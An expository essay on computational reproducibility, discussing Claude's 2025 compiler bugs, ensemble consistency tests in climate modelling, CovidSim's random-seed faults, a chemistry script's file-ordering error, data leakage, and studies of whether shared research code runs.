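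Faults in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip, can be harder to trace. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, published an account of three bugs that had intermittently degraded Claude's responses. InfoQ (2025) reports that a change to how Claude selected its next token had triggered one of them, a hidden fault in the compiler for Google's TPU chips. It affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. At the same time, a routing error was affecting other requests, up to 16 percent of those to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, and a misconfigured server was corrupting some output. Claude ran on three kinds of chip, and the symptoms differed between them, so the complaints didn't suggest a single cause.

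A 12 September update to Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that one of the issues also affected an older model, Opus 3. The company reversed the change that had triggered the compiler fault, first for Haiku 3.5 and then for Opus 3. It couldn't reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Engineers can therefore remove a suspected fault without reproducing it, although they may never learn whether it was there.

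Identical runs wouldn't necessarily have exposed the compiler fault. If a compiler mistranslates a program the same way each time, the program gives the same wrong answer each time. To notice the error, engineers must compare the answer with a known correct result, for example, or with the same calculation on another kind of chip. Correct results from different chips may not match bit for bit, so comparing across chips requires a tolerance.

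### How climate modellers check their code

Climate modelling most seriously challenges the claim that debugging needs identical bits. The Community Earth System Model (CESM), which scientists worldwide use to study past and future climates, had about 1.5 million lines of code in 2015. Moving it to a new computer changes the rounding, and because the simulated atmosphere is chaotic, the simulated weather soon differs. Modellers used to check such a move by simulating several hundred years, typically 400, on the new machine and asking a senior climate scientist to approve the results.

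Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced this with a statistical test. It checks whether new runs differ from a set of trusted runs by more than the trusted runs differ from one another. The test has five steps:

1. On a trusted machine, modellers simulate one year 151 times. The runs differ only in tiny random changes to the starting temperatures, of the order of $10^{-14}$.
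2. They average each of 120 atmospheric variables over the year and the whole globe.
3. Many of these variables rise and fall together, so the modellers use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to convert them into uncorrelated combinations called components. They keep the first 50.
4. They run the changed version three times. A component fails in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from the trusted average.
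5. The changed version fails the test if at least three components each fail in at least two of the three runs.

These rules keep false alarms rare. If the components follow bell curves, an unchanged model has a 4.6 percent chance of failing on a given component in one run, and a 0.6 percent chance of failing on it in at least two of the three runs. The chance that three or more of the 50 components fail in at least two runs is about 0.35 percent. Baker and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent and achieved it in their simulations.

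Using components also lets the test catch strange combinations of normal values. Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *The ensemble consistency test*, give the example of heavy rain and no clouds. Either could be normal alone, but together they would suggest an error.

### What the ensemble test catches

Baker and colleagues first tried five changes that shouldn't affect the climate, such as using a different compiler, and all five passed. They then changed 11 physical settings that scientists expected to matter, and ten failed. The exception was a setting for horizontal diffusion, which mainly affects small-scale extremes that a yearly global average hides.

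The test also found real faults. An early version failed on Mira, a supercomputer, but passed on every other machine. The developers eventually traced this to an error in the cloud code that appeared only on machines that store a number's bytes in the opposite order. Later, a new version of the sea-ice code failed on every machine, although it had passed its own tests and its developers believed it wouldn't change the climate. The failures led them to several errors. One compiler version with aggressive optimisation failed on 38 of the 50 components. Finding a fault in a compiler would have taken too long, so the developers avoided that version.

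Rerunning the program on the same machine and comparing the outputs bit by bit might not have revealed any of these faults, because a faulty program can produce the same wrong output each time.

Later versions of the test use far shorter simulations. For a recent version of CESM, Price-Broncucia and colleagues recommend 1,800 trusted runs of only seven time steps each, with 130 components. The trusted runs are done once for each reference version, and testing a changed version still takes only three runs.

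They also tested a realistic programming mistake in another atmospheric model, MPAS-A. In the top three layers of the atmosphere, the model sets minimum viscosities of one third, two thirds and all of a fixed value. The researchers rewrote the code for this in a more general form, once correctly and once with an *off-by-one error*, a common mistake in which a count starts or stops one place too early or too late. The faulty version set the minimums to zero, one third and two thirds.

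Neither rewrite matched the original bit for bit, and simple measures of the difference did little to distinguish the correct version from the faulty one. After six simulated hours, the typical difference in horizontal wind from the original was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one. The ensemble test separated them clearly. The researchers ran each version 30 times and tested every possible set of three runs. The correct version failed in 0.22 percent of the sets and the faulty one in all of them.

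A team needs 392 runs when it compares only the final accuracy, which is a single noisy number. The ensemble test needs only three new runs because it takes many measurements early in each run and compares them with a large trusted sample. A machine-learning team could probably do something similar by comparing each layer's outputs and gradients after a few updates, though it would have to find out which differences matter.

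### What it misses

The ensemble test doesn't show which of two versions is right, because fixing a bug can cause a failure just as introducing one can. Averaging over the globe can also hide errors that move heat or rain from one region to another without changing the total, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues note that this happened in tests of an ocean model. The test may also miss small errors. Changing any of four physical settings in MPAS-A by 10 percent always caused a failure, but for three of them, much smaller changes often passed. *HECT* (2020) proposes a version for high-dimensional data meant to overcome some of the original test's limitations.

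Some failures are hard to interpret. When the researchers moved MPAS-A to a new supercomputer with its default settings, 88 percent of the sets failed. The new machine used an instruction that multiplies and adds with a single rounding. When they switched that instruction off, only 0.1 percent failed. The researchers don't know exactly how the instruction affects the results, so the failures could be false alarms or signs that some part of the model is too sensitive to rounding.

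Developers still have to find the cause of a failure. *Making root cause analysis feasible for large code bases* (2018) describes one CESM failure that took data analysis, knowledge of climate science, experience with the code and intuition to explain. This supports a narrower form of Hill's argument: a statistical test can detect a fault without bit-identical output, but exact comparisons make it much easier to trace the fault to one edit or one line of code.

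CESM's developers use both methods. Baker and colleagues expect the same version of the model to give bit-identical output on the same machine with the same number of processors. If an edit leaves the output bit-identical, the developers need no statistical test. They use the ensemble test when a legitimate change, such as a new compiler, makes bit-identical output impossible. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (2025) reports that climate modellers increasingly use such tests.

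AI systems that translate old scientific programs into newer languages have made the problem more common. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an agent translated NICAM, an atmospheric model, from Fortran to C++. The checks included tests of individual routines, short simulations and a simplified ensemble test, in which both versions simulated ten days from the same slightly altered starting temperatures.

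*An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) required the translated model to match the original's long-term statistics, but not to reproduce its output bit for bit. After five simulated years, average sea-surface temperatures typically differed by 0.006 °C. The speed and direction of the sea ice agreed less well, with a correlation of about 0.92. Comparing one run of each version doesn't show whether that gap is natural variation or a small error in the translation. The modellers could find out by using an ensemble of runs of the original.

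### Small tests and recorded runs

Programmers can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing small parts of a program separately. A *unit test* gives one function an input with a known answer. For example, the average of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 should be 0.2. In Python, adding the numbers in that order and dividing by three gives 0.20000000000000004, while adding them in reverse order gives 0.19999999999999998. A test for exactly 0.2 would reject both results. A test with a tolerance of one part in a billion would accept them and still reject 0.3, the result of dividing by two by mistake.

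Tolerances work well in unit tests because rounding errors have little time to grow in a short calculation. A unit test would have caught the off-by-one error in MPAS-A immediately, since a minimum of zero is clearly different from one third. After six simulated hours, the same error was almost impossible to tell from harmless rounding by the size of the difference alone.

Unit tests can miss faults that appear only when parts work together, as happened with the sea-ice code. A complete simulation often has no known answer to compare with. *Property Testing for Ocean Models. Can We Specify It?* (2025) describes a partial solution, which is to check properties that must hold whatever the right answer is. The developers of MOM6, an ocean model, rotate the simulated region by 90 degrees and check that the result is the same apart from the rotation. A program that gives identical bits on every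 run can still fail such a test.

When a program needs randomness, developers can record the random values from each run, which lets them draw fresh values every time and replay only the runs that fail. Chen and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at Huawei, who were reluctant to fix seeds during testing because different random draws expose more faults. But when a test failed, they had trouble making it fail again.

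Since recording takes almost no extra time, a team on a tight budget could record every run and leave the slower deterministic operations off. If one run in a hundred scored 74 percent, the team could recreate its starting weights, shuffling and dropout. The low score would probably return if any of these had caused it, but probably not if it depended on the exact rounding.

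## Whether unrepeatable code makes conclusions irreproducible

Exact comparisons help programmers find some faults faster, but a conclusion can be sound even if its authors never made one. Hill's group accepts that reproducing a conclusion requires only similar results, but argues that it also requires a sound, repeatable program. The table includes a counterexample, in which runs of the same program differ and the conclusion still holds, along with cases for the other three combinations.

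| | The conclusion held up | The conclusion did not hold up |
|---|---|---|
| Runs repeat exactly | Changing one bit of a network's weights can change its final predictions | Some values from a chemistry script, and some forecasts of civil war |
| Runs with the same seed can differ | The main findings of an influential report on COVID-19 | A ranking of two ResNets from one unlucky run of each |

Summers and Dinneen had to make training deterministic before they could test the effect of changing a single bit. Otherwise, rounding would have made the two runs diverge anyway, and nobody could have attributed the difference to the changed bit. Repeatability is necessary for questions about what one small change does to one run.

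The ResNet ranking comes from Pham's fixed-seed runs, in which a single run of each network could have put the weaker one ahead.

### CovidSim and its seeds

On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published Report 9, which estimated how measures such as home isolation and school closures would affect deaths from COVID-19 and demand for intensive care. It predicted more than half a million deaths in the UK if the government took no such measures. The UK went into lockdown later that month.

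The team had simulated the UK's population person by person, with homes, schools and workplaces. Whenever an infected person meets an uninfected one, the program randomly determines whether the virus spreads. The original code was reportedly a single file of 15,000 lines, and Imperial did not publish it. In April the team released a reworked version, CovidSim, with help from Microsoft and GitHub, a code-sharing site.

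CovidSim takes four random seeds. According to the instructions on the team's GitHub account, mrc-ide, two control how the program builds the population and its network of contacts, and the other two control the epidemic. In the original code, runs with the same four seeds could still differ because several threads assigned people to schools and workplaces at the same time, so the network could depend on which thread finished first. A user also reported that CovidSim gave different output on different computers.

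Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found a more surprising fault. Building the network takes time, so CovidSim can save it to a file and load it in later runs. The researchers ran the program twice with identical settings, except that the second run loaded the network saved by the first. *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (Denim, 2020) reports that the predictions differed by around 80,000 deaths after 80 days. Running the program on a single thread did not fix this.

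The developers traced the fault to the seeds. CovidSim had once switched to the second pair of seeds after setting up the network, so building the network and loading it gave the same results, but a later edit broke this. Building a network uses up random numbers, unlike loading one, so the Edinburgh team's two runs presumably began the epidemic at different points in the random stream and, in effect, simulated two different epidemics.

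Much of the gap of 80,000 deaths could have come from random variation in timing. In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) found that CovidSim runs with different random numbers varied by around 5 percent in total deaths and by around five days in when infections peaked. As a hypothetical example, suppose 500,000 deaths follow a bell curve over time with a standard deviation of two weeks. About 14,000 people would die each day near the peak, so moving the curve by five days would change the running total there by about 70,000 without changing the final total.

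### What the critics concluded

Denim, a pseudonymous software engineer writing for a website that opposed lockdowns, argued that code with such faults was unusable for science, that journals should retract every paper based on it, and that academic epidemiology should lose its funding.

David Richards and Konstantin Boudnik of the data company WANdisco made a similar case in the Sunday Telegraph. They wrote that a model must give the same results from the same starting parameters, or nobody can know whether it is reliable. Boland and Zolfagharifard repeated the criticism in the newspaper's news report, *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts* (2020). Richards and Boudnik also objected that the model seemed to use Fortran, an old programming language. The released version is in C++, although the programmer John Carmack, who had helped clean up the code, thought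 parts of it looked like a machine translation from Fortran.

Denim's best point was about testing. On 4 April the developers had written that they hadn't had time to work out a regression test that would allow small variations without letting the figures "drift over time". Without one, they had no automatic way to tell a harmless difference from a new bug. Climate modellers had solved much the same problem with ensemble tests.

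The developers argued that the model is random by design, so users should run it with many seeds and average the results. This is a good answer to the fault that the Edinburgh team found. A run that starts at the wrong point in the random stream is still a fair draw, so the fault should not have shifted the average. But averaging can't remove an error that pushes every run in the same direction, and a team that has grown used to unexplained differences between runs may overlook such an error.

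The defence also didn't match what the team did for Report 9. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* states that the report used one simulation, while the later check averaged ten. With a spread of around 5 percent, one run was enough to show that an uncontrolled epidemic would overwhelm hospitals, but not to rank two policies whose predicted deaths differed by a few percent.

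Imperial also replied that the government had never relied on a single model, and that several groups with different models had reached the same conclusion about hospitals. This is the stronger defence, because a bug in Ferguson's code could not have affected the other groups' programs.

### What the reruns recovered

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, reran the Report 9 analysis for CODECHECK, a project in which independent researchers run the code behind papers and certify the outcome. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. By then the developers had made CovidSim deterministic for a given set of seeds and number of threads.

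Eglen's summary files were identical to those Ferguson had produced with the same version of the code. Most of the numbers differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5 percent, and the trends were the same. Imperial gives three reasons for the differences: the new code built its network deterministically, it used slightly different population data, and the results were averages of ten runs.

The exact match therefore shows that the new program was repeatable, but only the approximate match is evidence about the published report. The University of Cambridge points out that Eglen did not review the epidemiology. A headline such as Nature's *Critiqued coronavirus simulation gets thumbs up from code-checking efforts* (2020) is accurate about the code but could easily lead readers to think that more than the code was approved.

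Rice and colleagues, also at Edinburgh, reran the report's scenarios with the public code and got essentially the same tables. They also confirmed the report's strangest result, that closing schools and universities *increases* total deaths in the model when the government is already isolating cases, quarantining their households and asking people over 70 to keep their distance. The closures hold back the first wave, so more people are still susceptible when the measures end, and the later waves reach more of the elderly.

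That result held with new population data, a new way of building the network and an increase from one run to ten. CovidSim is therefore good evidence that a conclusion can hold even if runs of the program that produced it differ. But Eglen and the Edinburgh team both used Imperial's code, so a mistake in how it models the spread of infection would have affected their results too.

### How much the seeds mattered

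A February 2021 sensitivity analysis of CovidSim measured a different source of uncertainty, the values that modellers feed into the program. The researchers also had access to the original, unpublished code. They reproduced the results of Report 9 exactly on Microsoft's Azure cloud, but could not do so on a Linux machine. The original program was therefore repeatable in at least one environment, and its place in the table depends on how and where someone ran it.

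The researchers used the public version for the main analysis. They identified 940 input parameters, varied 60 of them, and kept the 19 that seemed to matter most. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, drawing the 19 values from plausible ranges.

In one scenario, Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths, and the updated code predicted 9,500 on average. With uncertain inputs, the average prediction was almost double that, and some unlikely outcomes were five or six times higher. The inputs' standard deviations averaged 19.5 percent of their means. For the predictions, the figure was 61 percent in this scenario and 39 percent in the other, so the model magnified the relative uncertainty two to three times.

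These spreads are roughly 8 to 12 times the 5 percent that Rice and colleagues found between random runs, although the scenarios differed. Three inputs explained between half and two thirds of the variation in deaths: the time between infection and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolate. Making the code bit-for-bit repeatable would not have reduced the variation from these inputs.

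The predictions also fitted the real death toll poorly in both scenarios, partly because the simulated epidemic started too late. Rice and colleagues got a much better fit by assuming that each infected person initially infects 3 to 3.5 others, rather than the 2.2 or 2.4 assumed in Report 9's mitigation scenarios. Rerunning the code with the original inputs reproduces the poor fit.

Even when a program is deterministic, modellers can't cleanly compare two policies by running each one once. Many epidemic simulations take all their random numbers from one generator. If schools close in one run and stay open in another, one run soon uses a random number that the other doesn't. From then on, the two runs use the same numbers for different purposes, so the difference between their results includes a good deal of noise. Modellers still have to average over many runs, as the CovidSim developers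 advised.

### The order of the files

CovidSim's critics worried that it gave different answers on the same machine. A set of chemistry scripts had the opposite problem. Each computer gave the same answer every time, but on some computers that answer was wrong. Bhandari Neupane and colleagues at the University of Hawaii described the fault in 2019, after using the scripts to work out the structure of compounds from a cyanobacterium.

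Chemists often identify a molecule by its *chemical shifts*, which measure how its atoms respond in a strong magnetic field. They compute the shifts that each candidate structure should have and look for the best match. A molecule can bend into several shapes, and low-energy shapes are more common, so the computed shift is a weighted average:

$$\bar{\delta} = \sum_i p_i\,\delta_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{-E_i/kT}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j/kT}}$$

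Here $\delta_i$ is the shift for shape $i$, $E_i$ is its energy, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy.

The scripts, which Willoughby, Jansma and Hoye had published in 2014, read the energies from one set of files and the shifts from another. They paired the two by position, so the first energy went with the first shift. But the Python function that lists the files doesn't guarantee an order. The two lists happened to match on some systems, but on others the scripts paired some shapes' shifts with the energy of a different shape.

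In an invented example, a molecule has two shapes with shifts of 170 and 180, and their energies give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The correct average shift is 171, but swapping the energies makes it 179. In the Hawaii team's test, the scripts gave the correct value of 173.2 on Windows 10 and an older version of macOS, but 172.7 on a newer macOS and 172.4 on Ubuntu Linux. Errors of that size can matter when two candidate structures have similar shifts.

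The program used no random numbers or competing threads, so a chemist who reran it on the same computer with the same files would have got identical output. The error came to light because someone ran the program on a different computer. Repeatability therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result, and here it could have given false reassurance.

The case also partly supports Hill's insistence on strict agreement. In a calculation this short, rounding should affect only the last few of 16 digits, so a difference in the third or fourth digit had to have another cause. Researchers who expect different computers to disagree a little might have ignored it. The fix was simply to sort the files before pairing them.

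### Errors that survive every seed

Running the code on a different machine wouldn't expose *data leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training. The model then does well on the test for reasons that won't apply to new cases. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers.

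Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is the prediction of civil wars. They found leakage in political science studies that had reported that complex machine-learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One team, for instance, had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which carried information from one to the other. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression.

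A rerun of the faulty code would have reproduced the complex models' advantage. New random seeds might not have exposed the error either, as a simulation in the standard textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) shows. It uses 50 cases, split equally between two classes, and 5,000 measurements that are all noise, so any classifier's true error rate on new cases is 50 percent. The analyst first picks the 100 measurements that correlate best with the classes across all 50 cases, then splits the data to train and test a classifier. Over 50 simulations, the average measured error was 3 percent.

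A conclusion can therefore survive both an identical rerun and a rerun with new random draws, and still be false. To discover that, someone has to collect new data or notice the mistake in the analysis. Kapoor and Narayanan could find the mistakes in the civil-war studies because the code and data were available. They needed code that they could read, correct and run to see how the results changed, but its output didn't have to be identical bit for bit.

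### Drummond's objection

In *Replicability is not Reproducibility: Nor is it Good Science* (2009), Chris Drummond used the problem of repeated errors to argue against the effort to make code rerunnable. He said a second experiment is valuable because it differs from the first. If two experiments with different equipment and methods agree, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of either. Rerunning an author's program removes those differences, so at best it guards against fraud. Drummond thought this benefit too small to justify the work that a general requirement to submit code would create for authors and reviewers.

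A simple formula makes the argument more precise. Write a result as

$$r = q + b + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is the true value, $b$ is the error that the method and code make on every run, and $\varepsilon$ is the luck of one run. If a second experiment has errors $b'$ and $\varepsilon'$, its result differs from the first as follows:

| Second experiment | Difference between the results |
|---|---|
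| Identical rerun | 0 |
| Same code, new random draws | $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$ |
| New code, written independently | $(b' - b) + (\varepsilon' - \varepsilon)$ |

An identical rerun gives a difference of zero from the original result, however large the errors are. New draws show how much the result varies by chance. Only independent work can reveal the systematic error $b$, and only if the second team doesn't make the same mistake.

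Philosophers have raised a similar objection to repeating laboratory experiments. Sikorski and Andreoletti (2023), in *Epistemic Functions of Replicability in Experimental Sciences*, discuss Uljana Feest's argument that a close copy of an experiment can help rule out random error but also copies any bias in the design. They reply that replication is always useful, partly because a successful copy makes it unlikely that the original result was an accident. That reply works for laboratory experiments, where a copy uses new subjects or samples, but not for an identical rerun of a program, which repeats any accident that affected the original result.

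Another of their points does count against Drummond. They note that when a very different experiment fails to confirm a result, the failure provides little insight because it has too many possible causes. In the formula, new code gives a single number that mixes both teams' errors and luck. Drummond's varied tests are better at revealing that something is wrong, but they don't show where the problem is.

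### Doubts about open code

Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, agree with Drummond and also argue that sharing code can make science worse, because it removes the pressure to write a paper that others can follow. Without code, other researchers have to rebuild the method from the text, and a method that nobody can rebuild is forgotten unless its authors explain it better.

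Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method that represents words as lists of numbers. They know of no successful reconstruction from the paper alone; researchers used the released code or translated it directly into other languages. No one publicly documented until 2019 that the code carries out different steps from those the paper describes. Raff and Farris think the field would have been better off in the long run if the code had stayed private, because failed attempts to rebuild word2vec would have forced its inventors to correct the description.

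That conclusion is hard to accept from this example, because someone needed the code to discover that it didn't match the paper. Without it, researchers who failed to rebuild word2vec might just as well have blamed themselves and given up. Raff and Farris admit that they don't know how to design a good experiment on the question, and they stress that they don't oppose open code in general.

Their second example is Adam, a popular method for choosing the size of each training update. Many people have rebuilt it successfully because it is simple. The code did no harm in this case, but neither it nor the paper explains how Adam's inventors chose the default settings, which later turned out to be poor for some tasks.

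Raff and Farris are more convincing when they argue that reviewers can run a program, see that it works and never check whether it does what the paper describes. They also cite Les Hatton's studies from the 1990s. In those studies, independently written programs for the same calculation received identical inputs and agreed to only one significant figure, although each could have passed a test of repeatability.

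### Finding out why two results disagree

Plesser disagrees with Drummond and considers it essential to preserve the code, scripts and input data. If a rerun succeeds, others can build on the work. If it fails, they can use the preserved files to find out whether different system software or a real error in the code caused the failure. Antunes and Hill similarly answer Drummond that researchers who can run the original program can look for the source of a disagreement.

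Plesser's example is the work of Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two biostatisticians who tried in 2009 to retrace studies that claimed to predict, from gene activity in laboratory cell lines, which cancer drugs would work for a patient. They found that some gene lists had slipped by one row and so named the wrong genes, and that some data had the labels "sensitive" and "resistant" swapped. A new study of different patients might have failed to confirm the predictions, but it couldn't have revealed that the gene lists had slipped by a row.

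Suppose a second team writes its own version of classifier A and gets 88 percent accuracy where the paper reports 91. With only the paper, the team can't tell whether its own program, the original or an unstated setting is responsible. With the original code, it can give both programs the same images and compare their outputs after each stage. If the outputs match after loading but not after rescaling, the cause is in the rescaling.

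Finding the cause of a three-percentage-point difference doesn't require bit-identical runs, because the cause is probably much larger than rounding. But run-to-run variation makes the search slower.

The Edinburgh team found that two CovidSim runs that should have been identical were not, and this led the developers to a mistake in how the code handled seeds. An average over many runs would have hidden it. The mistake had little effect on the conclusions, but nobody could have known that before finding it.

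Drummond is mostly right that a varied test is far more useful than an identical rerun for learning whether a claim is true. His critics are mostly right that when two tests have already disagreed, a program that still runs is often the quickest way to learn why. Repeatability helps explain such disagreements, but a lack of it is rarely the obstacle, because researchers often can't get the code to run at all.

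### How often shared code works

In the early 2010s, Christian Collberg and Todd Proebsting measured how often they could obtain the code behind computer-systems papers and *build* it, which means turning it into a program that can run. The University of Arizona's *Repeatability in Computer Science* describes the method. They took 601 papers from ACM conferences and journals, looked for the code in each article and on the web, and emailed the authors if they found none.

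After excluding papers that had no code behind their results, needed special hardware or shared authors with other papers in the sample, they had 402 left. Their 2016 article in the ACM's magazine gives the results:

| Outcome | Papers | Share of 402 |
|---|---|---|
| Built within 30 minutes | 130 | 32% |
| Built, but took longer | 64 | 16% |
| Did not build, but the authors said it should | 23 | 6% |
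| Did not build | 9 | 2% |
| Authors declined or couldn't provide the code | 146 | 36% |
| Authors did not reply | 30 | 7% |

The main obstacle was obtaining the code. The researchers built 194 of the 226 programs they obtained. They called this "weak repeatability" because they didn't run the experiments, so a program could pass their test and still give a different answer every time. The figures are also more than ten years old, and many conferences have since introduced artifact reviews and badges.

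In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 30 highly cited AI papers, using the original materials where they could get them. They dropped eight papers that needed data or hardware they couldn't obtain. Of the other 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five.

Sharing code seemed to make a large difference. The team fully or partly reproduced 86 percent of the papers that shared both code and data, but only 33 percent of those that shared data alone. With 22 papers in total, those must be 6 out of 7 and 5 out of 15. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

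Successful reproduction was associated with good documentation of the data but not of the code, and even incomplete code was useful. This fits Plesser's view of what code is for, because a researcher can learn from a messy script which settings the authors used, even if the script no longer runs.

An earlier study by Raff gives some reason to doubt that papers with shared code are easier to reproduce simply because their authors are more careful. In 2019, Raff reported trying to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He failed with 36 percent of them, as Raff and Farris recall, and whether the authors had released code did not significantly predict success. If careful authors were the whole explanation, papers with released code should have been easier to rebuild from the text as well.

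Results are no better in infectious-disease modelling. Researchers tried to reproduce the field's 100 most cited papers from the COVID-19 period, and succeeded completely with 11 and partly with another 22.

None of these studies measured bitwise repeatability. Samuel and Mietchen's *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2024) came closer. Notebooks store code with its output, so a program can rerun the code and compare the new output with the saved one. Samuel and Mietchen installed the required software for 10,388 notebooks and ran them automatically. Only 1,203 ran without an error. Of those, 879 gave the same results as the saved output and 324 did not.

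Failures to run thus outnumbered changed results by about 28 to 1. Missing files and incompatible software versions stop a program before its random seeds or rounding can affect the results. The 324 notebooks with different results are the closest these studies come to a count of unrepeatable programs, but an automatic comparison can't show whether the papers' conclusions would have changed.
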